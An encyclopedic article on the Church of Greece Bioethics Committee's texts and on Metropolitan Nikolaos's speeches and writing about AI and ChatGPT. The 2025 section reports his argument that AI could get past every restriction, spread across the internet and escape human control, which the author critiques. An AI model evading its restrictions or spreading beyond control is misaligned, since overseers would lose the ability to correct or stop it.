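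The committee held that a conscious patient may refuse treatment and that a doctor who respects the refusal is not guilty of homicide, although he should try to persuade the patient to accept treatment. When there is no hope of recovery, it allowed doctors to avoid aggressive measures that only add suffering. It also allowed painkillers that end up shortening life, because the relief is certain while the death is neither immediate nor certain. Many ethicists would justify the same dose by the doctor's intention, but the committee's argument depends on the death being uncertain, so it would not cover a dose that was sure to kill. The committee was uneasy about actively stopping artificial feeding, which it thought would burden the conscience with a share in the death.

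### Assisted reproduction

In the text of 11 January 2006, the Church of Greece treated an embryo as a human being with a soul from conception, and therefore held that a couple should not create embryos that would never have the chance to be born. The committee's other main concern was that a child should come from the union of a married couple, without a third person. It would not recommend assisted reproduction as a solution to infertility and preferred adoption, but it allowed some techniques as a dispensation.

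| Technique | The committee's position |
|---|---|
| Insemination with the husband's sperm | Accepts it as a dispensation, if both spouses agree |
| In vitro fertilisation (IVF) with the couple's own sperm and eggs | Accepts it as a dispensation, if doctors fertilise only as many eggs as they will implant |
| Injecting a single sperm into an egg | Has ethical reservations |
| Genetic testing of embryos | Has reservations, except where the aim is treatment or prevention |
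| Adopting another couple's spare embryo | Leaves the question open |
| Donated sperm or eggs | Rejects it, but does not call it adultery |
| Surrogate motherhood | Rejects it, although it sees some good in the motive |
| Freezing, destroying or experimenting on spare embryos | Rejects it |
| IVF for unmarried women, older women or homosexual couples, or with a dead husband's sperm | Rejects it |
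| Reproductive cloning | Rejects it |

The committee was gentle with infertile couples and warned their families not to pressure them. But it was harsh about homosexual couples, calling their use of these techniques an "ethical perversion".

The rule against spare embryos was hard to follow in 2006. Doctors could not easily freeze eggs, as the committee noted, so they usually fertilised all the eggs they collected and froze the extra embryos. Clinics have since learned to freeze eggs reliably, which makes the rule easier to follow.

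Greek law was far more permissive. According to the committee, Law 3089 of 2002 allowed donated sperm and eggs, surrogacy, single motherhood, the use of a dead father's sperm and experiments on embryos. The committee complained that legislators had avoided the word "embryo" by writing "fertilised egg" and "reproductive material", and had said nothing about the child's interests.

### Dementia

The latest of the four texts, *Θεολογική και ηθική θεώρηση της άνοιας* ("A Theological and Ethical View of Dementia"), dates from 10 September 2012. Much of it reads like a policy paper, with sections on diagnosis, law and the state's duties. The committee treated people with dementia as persons who still have experiences and feelings, and believed that they sense the love of those around them even in the late stages.

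The committee's main practical advice is that patients should choose a representative while they still can, rather than rely on a living will, a document that sets out in advance which treatments they would refuse. It argued that healthy people know little about what dementia is like and may feel differently once they have it, and that treatments may improve in the meantime. It also warned that relatives worried about costs or waiting for an inheritance may press a vulnerable person to sign a living will.

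The representative should normally decide as the patient would have decided or, if nobody knows what that would be, in the patient's best interest. The committee stressed that this means weighing a treatment's benefits and burdens, not judging whether the patient's life is worth living. It also held that doctors should tell patients their diagnosis, even those who would rather not know, because patients need time to put their affairs in order.

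This caution about advance decisions is in slight tension with the 1999 text, in which the committee made an advance decision the only proper basis for becoming a donor. One could defend the difference on the grounds that someone with dementia is still conscious and may have come to want something else, but a brain-dead donor, if brain death is death, can no longer change his or her mind.

### State bodies, work abroad and influence

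The diocese says that Nikolaos spent twenty years as a member of the National Transplant Organisation, seven on the ethics committee of the national medicines agency and five on the National Council for Research and Technology. It gives no dates and does not describe his work on these bodies. He confirmed his membership of the transplant organisation in his lecture on transplants, where he said it hurt him to watch the rivalry among transplant doctors.

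He has also represented the Bioethics Committee at the Council of Europe, the World Council of Churches, the Vatican and the Anglican Church. The diocese is the only source for this, and it does not describe any of the meetings. A public hearing at the European Parliament in July 2001 is better documented. The committee prepared a short statement on human genetics for the hearing, though the published version does not name the speaker. In it, the Church of Greece welcomed the decoding of the human genome, warned against eugenics and asked for independent bioethics committees open to religious views.

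There is no good evidence that any of the four texts changed a law. The committee recorded that parliament passed the 2002 law on assisted reproduction despite the Church's public objections. It set out its objections to the transplant law only after that law had passed, and the speaker in 2001 was still asking for changes. It wanted no change to the law on euthanasia, since the Greek penal code already punished assisted suicide and killing at a patient's request.

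It is also unclear whether the transplantation text led to more donations. Several years after it appeared, Nikolaos complained that the Church was still inactive or gave ambiguous answers, and he blamed this inertia for the move to presumed consent. He said for years Greeks had donated more organs while alive than after death. In his view, the average Greek would more readily give an organ to his own child than give his dead child's organs to a stranger.

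The texts' use in teaching is more visible. The University of Athens has the Greek text on transplantation on its online course platform, and extracts on transplants and euthanasia appeared in February 2025 on what seems to be a school class page.

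## From bioethics to artificial intelligence

Nikolaos has addressed artificial intelligence (AI) under his own name, mainly in two speeches to the Hierarchy, in 2019 and 2025, and in an article on ChatGPT published between them. None of the Bioethics Committee's four main texts deals with AI, so his views on it have less official weight than the committee's texts on transplants or euthanasia.

### The 2019 address

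On 10 October 2019 he gave the Hierarchy a long talk entitled *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη: Πόσο ευφυής και πόσο σοφή;* ("Artificial Intelligence: How Clever and How Wise?"). The decision to brief the bishops came out of a discussion in the previous Standing Holy Synod, whose members had noticed how much AI occupied young people. Nikolaos did not say why he was chosen, but he was an obvious choice because he chaired the Bioethics Committee and had degrees in physics and engineering. He apologised for accepting the task, since he was not a specialist and found the subject hard to grasp in depth.

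He approached AI through medicine. Until recently, he said, technology had made up for abilities in which humans were weaker than animals, such as strength and speed. Now it was reaching the brain and the genes, which he thought set humans apart. He discussed embryo selection, gene editing and brain implants before AI, which he classed with genetic "corrections" as an attempt to improve on human beings rather than treat illness. This explains why a bioethicist would concern himself with AI.

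The technical part owed little to his own research. His footnotes cite Greek news sites, Wikipedia, the popular historian Yuval Noah Harari and a public talk by the engineer Michalis Bletsas. He mistakenly called the board game Go "Alpha Go", the name of a computer program that plays it, and wrongly expected a self-driving car from Google and Nissan to go on sale in 2020. He assured the bishops that AI did not threaten existing jobs, but a few pages later listed unemployment among its ethical problems.

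He said the greatest confusion was between intelligence and consciousness. The two go together in humans, but computers had made enormous progress in intelligence and none in consciousness. Following Harari, he warned of a world with superintelligence and no consciousness, in which there would be no economic reason to invest in people because machines did the work better.

His main warning came from theological anthropology, the branch of theology concerned with human nature. Orthodox Christians believe that God made humans in his image and that they can share in God's life by grace, which they call deification. Nikolaos argued that people who try to build a superior version of themselves want to become gods without God. He thought this worse than ordinary idolatry, because an idolater at least worships a god he believes exists, while the maker of a humanoid machine worships his own product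 and so himself. Nikolaos saw the danger in the designer's possible "spiritual folly". He thought AI itself could do good and told the bishops that the Church had no reason to fear it.

He criticised the Church more sharply. He said that while scientists were trying to copy the brain, churchmen were quarrelling over religious education, precedence and which Churches should govern themselves, and he asked who could understand them.

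Other clergy were already working on the subject. Two days earlier, every bishop had received a booklet on technology and Orthodox theology by Metropolitan Chrysostomos of Messenia. Georgios Lekkas, a priest in the Church's office at the European Union, had proposed treating any attempt to cross human abilities with machines as a crime against humanity. He also wanted laws against AI systems that people could hardly tell from humans. Nikolaos praised Lekkas's intervention in a footnote but did not ask the bishops to endorse it. Orthodoxia News Agency reported that many bishops joined the discussion afterwards and talked of accepting scientific achievements and using them for people's benefit, but it did not report a decision.

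### Talking to ChatGPT

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, Nikolaos tried it, apparently while preparing a conference paper. He described the experiment in *Artificial Technology (ChatGPT)* (2024), an article in *Theologia*, the Holy Synod's quarterly journal. The journal's author note lists a PhD in biomedical technology from Harvard and MIT but gives no date or thesis title.

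Nikolaos asked ChatGPT which bioethical and theological problems it raised, and repeated his questions on different days. The answers were coherent but rather vague, and they differed each time. Then he asked for a hymn to Saint Nicholas in traditional Greek spelling. ChatGPT made a grammatical mistake and called the saint "almighty" and "savior of our souls", titles that belong only to God. Nikolaos still thought it had done very well for version 3.5, and he admitted that he found the conversation more and more fascinating.

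Nikolaos said that a chatbot answers quickly on any subject and never loses its temper, so the user begins to feel that someone is there. He called this an illusion. Although people understand what a chatbot writes, he argued, it does not understand the conversation and is not conscious of what it is "thinking". His main reason was that human consciousness is non-algorithmic, while a digital computer can only follow algorithms, or step-by-step rules, and so could never reproduce it.

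He took this premise from the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, and his scientific background shows more here than anywhere else in his writing on AI. Penrose begins with the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement that nobody can prove by those rules. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so their insight cannot consist of following the rules.

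Many logicians and philosophers reject this argument. Mathematicians cannot see that the statement is true unless they know that the rules are consistent, and nobody can show this for whatever rules a human brain might follow. Nikolaos presented the premise as true and did not mention the dispute.

His conclusion may still be right. Fluent answers from a system trained on a vast amount of human writing are weak evidence of understanding. But he also wrote that we do not know how chatbots think, which makes it harder to be certain that they do not understand.

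The article's bioethical concerns are more practical. He worried that chatbots would spread falsehoods and give dangerous advice, and that nobody would be able to tell who had written a scientific paper. He asked who would set ethical standards for AI and how anyone could apply them worldwide. He also expected many users to become dependent, as their awe of a seemingly magical partner turned into submission. As an example of AI's benefits, he described a boy in chronic pain whom 17 doctors had failed to diagnose in three years. The boy's mother entered his symptoms and scan results into ChatGPT, and the doctors agreed with its answer.

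His evidence is uneven. He cited the *American Journal of Bioethics* on misinformation and authorship, but relied on a blog post for the claim that GPT-4 had an IQ of 124. He also credited the model to Microsoft instead of OpenAI.

Much of the theology repeats the 2019 address almost word for word, so ChatGPT seems to have changed his examples more than his beliefs. One puzzling addition is his claim that AI lacks the freedom to err and "cannot make mistakes", which came a few pages after he corrected ChatGPT's hymn. He presumably meant that a machine cannot choose to do wrong.

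### The ten proposals of 2025

He was more alarmed when he addressed the Hierarchy again on 8 October 2025. He spoke about the Church and an "emerging new anthropology", meaning a new idea of what a human being is. In his title, he also changed his Greek term for AI from *noimosyni*, which suggests a mind, to *efyia*, which is closer to cleverness and which he had already recommended in 2019.

Στρουμπάκος (2025), in *Ιεραρχία 2025*, published the Synod's communiqué on the speech. Nikolaos told the bishops that AI was perhaps the greatest challenge in the Church's history, greater even than persecutions and heresies. He argued that persecutors and heretics had not denied God, but people who deify technology remove God from the things that exist. The comparison is weak for the twentieth century, when the Soviet state persecuted the Orthodox Church in the name of atheism.

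He then made ten proposals, which fall into four groups:

| What he asked of the Church | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn what it is and how it affects people (1); avoid both conspiracy theories and indifference (2) |
| Use and shape it | Use technology in administration, social work and pastoral care, relying mainly on young people who know it (3); build "our own algorithm" and "catechise" it to do only good (4) |
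| Teach, worship and live differently | Explain theology in clear modern language (5); protect the sacred mysteries from emotional illusions (6); stress prayer (7); live with signs and grace instead of talking about miracles (8) |
| Trust its own calling | Believe that it has God's answers to evil (9); bear witness to the faith instead of trying to reverse developments (10) |

Most of the proposals are about how the Church should live. Only the third and fourth involve doing anything with technology, and none is addressed to governments or AI companies. In his conclusion he warned that if the Church's life did not match its teaching, AI's god would seem more real than the Church's own.

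He explained the fourth proposal, the most unusual, on the same day in a speech titled *Βιοηθικές προσεγγίσεις* ("Bioethical Approaches") at the Athens Odeion, at the launch of a book on AI, human rights and democracy. He also raised legal questions, such as whether machines could bear responsibility for mistakes, and said that AI should assist doctors and judges without replacing them.

He argued that people must control AI but may be unable to. They cannot restrict a tool that has learned to get past every restriction, defeat an intelligence that can use the computing power of every device online, or shut out an algorithm that has already spread across the internet. The only sure method would be to switch off every computer and the world's electricity grid and start again, which would be catastrophic. He therefore proposed teaching AI moral principles, including humility, love and an inability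 to do evil, and suggested that the Church could help.

He did not say how. Developers already train chatbots to follow written principles, so the idea is not absurd, but nobody knows how to make a system incapable of doing harm. His first argument also weakens the idea, because a tool that can get past every restriction could presumably get past moral ones.

Orthodoxia News Agency gave a milder account of the speech. It reported that Nikolaos called AI a tool that is neither good nor bad and told an audience including Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis that progress is not the enemy of faith. Neither remark is in the published text. He may have added them when he spoke, but the text is a more reliable guide to his argument. He ends it by comparing AI to a motorway with no speed limit, on which bioethics provides the brakes and the steering wheel.

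### How the bishops responded

The bishops seem to have praised Nikolaos's address without adopting his proposals. The Synod wrote in its communiqué of 8 October that the Hierarchy *epidokimase* his thorough address, a verb that can mean "commended" or "approved". An English page, *The 10 Proposals for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), translates it as "applauded" but also carries a press report that the Synod "unanimously approved" his proposal. The communiqué does not mention a vote or refer the proposals to a committee, whereas the Synod used the word "decides" for the day's other subject, the status of monks. The bishops met again the next day, so a later decision is possible.

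A week earlier, the Synod had held a conference in Thessaloniki on Orthodox theology and technology, which included a session on AI. It later published the proceedings in *Theologia*.

It is unclear whether the Hierarchy returned to AI in 2026. In August, the columnist Παπαθανασόπουλος (2026) complained in *Σε αδράνεια η Ιεραρχία* that the bishops would meet from 6 to 8 October with no substantive topic. If he was right, they had no plans to take up the ten proposals.

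### What has dated and what has not

Nikolaos's claims about what AI can do soon became outdated. In the 2019 address he said that machines were clever but did not think, and that a system that gave legal advice could not do an unrelated job. He added that AI had not yet mastered text comprehension, translation or musical composition. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could translate, analyse legal documents and write software, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. These advances also refute his 2024 remark that AI "fails to innovate".

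He has changed his mind on some of this. In the Odeion speech, he said AI now had the power of thought and logic, and he listed creative thinking among the abilities in which it surpasses humans.

Nikolaos has not changed his account of what a person is. In 2019 and again in 2024 he asked whether a machine could love, weep, repent or join someone in the search for God, and plainly thought it could not. Doxastakis takes a similar view in *Personhood and artificial intelligence*, defining a person by freedom, love and communion instead of mental performance. Other bishops made the same distinction in 2026. In September the news site iefimerida reported Archbishop Elpidophoros of America as saying that AI can compose the words of a prayer but cannot pray. In October iNewsgr quoted Metropolitan Ignatios of Demetrias as saying that AI may know everything but will never love us.

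This view does not depend on how well AI performs, so performance can neither refute nor support it. If it is right, a flawless hymn would not make ChatGPT a person, so the mistakes in the hymn it wrote for Nikolaos are not evidence that it isn't one.

The strongest objection comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the test Nikolaos cites. In it, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the argument that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to humans. He replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to a machine if he wished. He added that the machine's builders would no more usurp God's role than parents do when they have children.

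This challenges both Nikolaos's confidence that a machine could never be a person and his charge that its makers are playing God. He did not discuss it in either address or in the 2024 article. He came closest to a reply in the article, where he said that humans are a creation of divine love and AI a product of human vanity. But that is about the makers' motives, and people sometimes have children out of vanity too.
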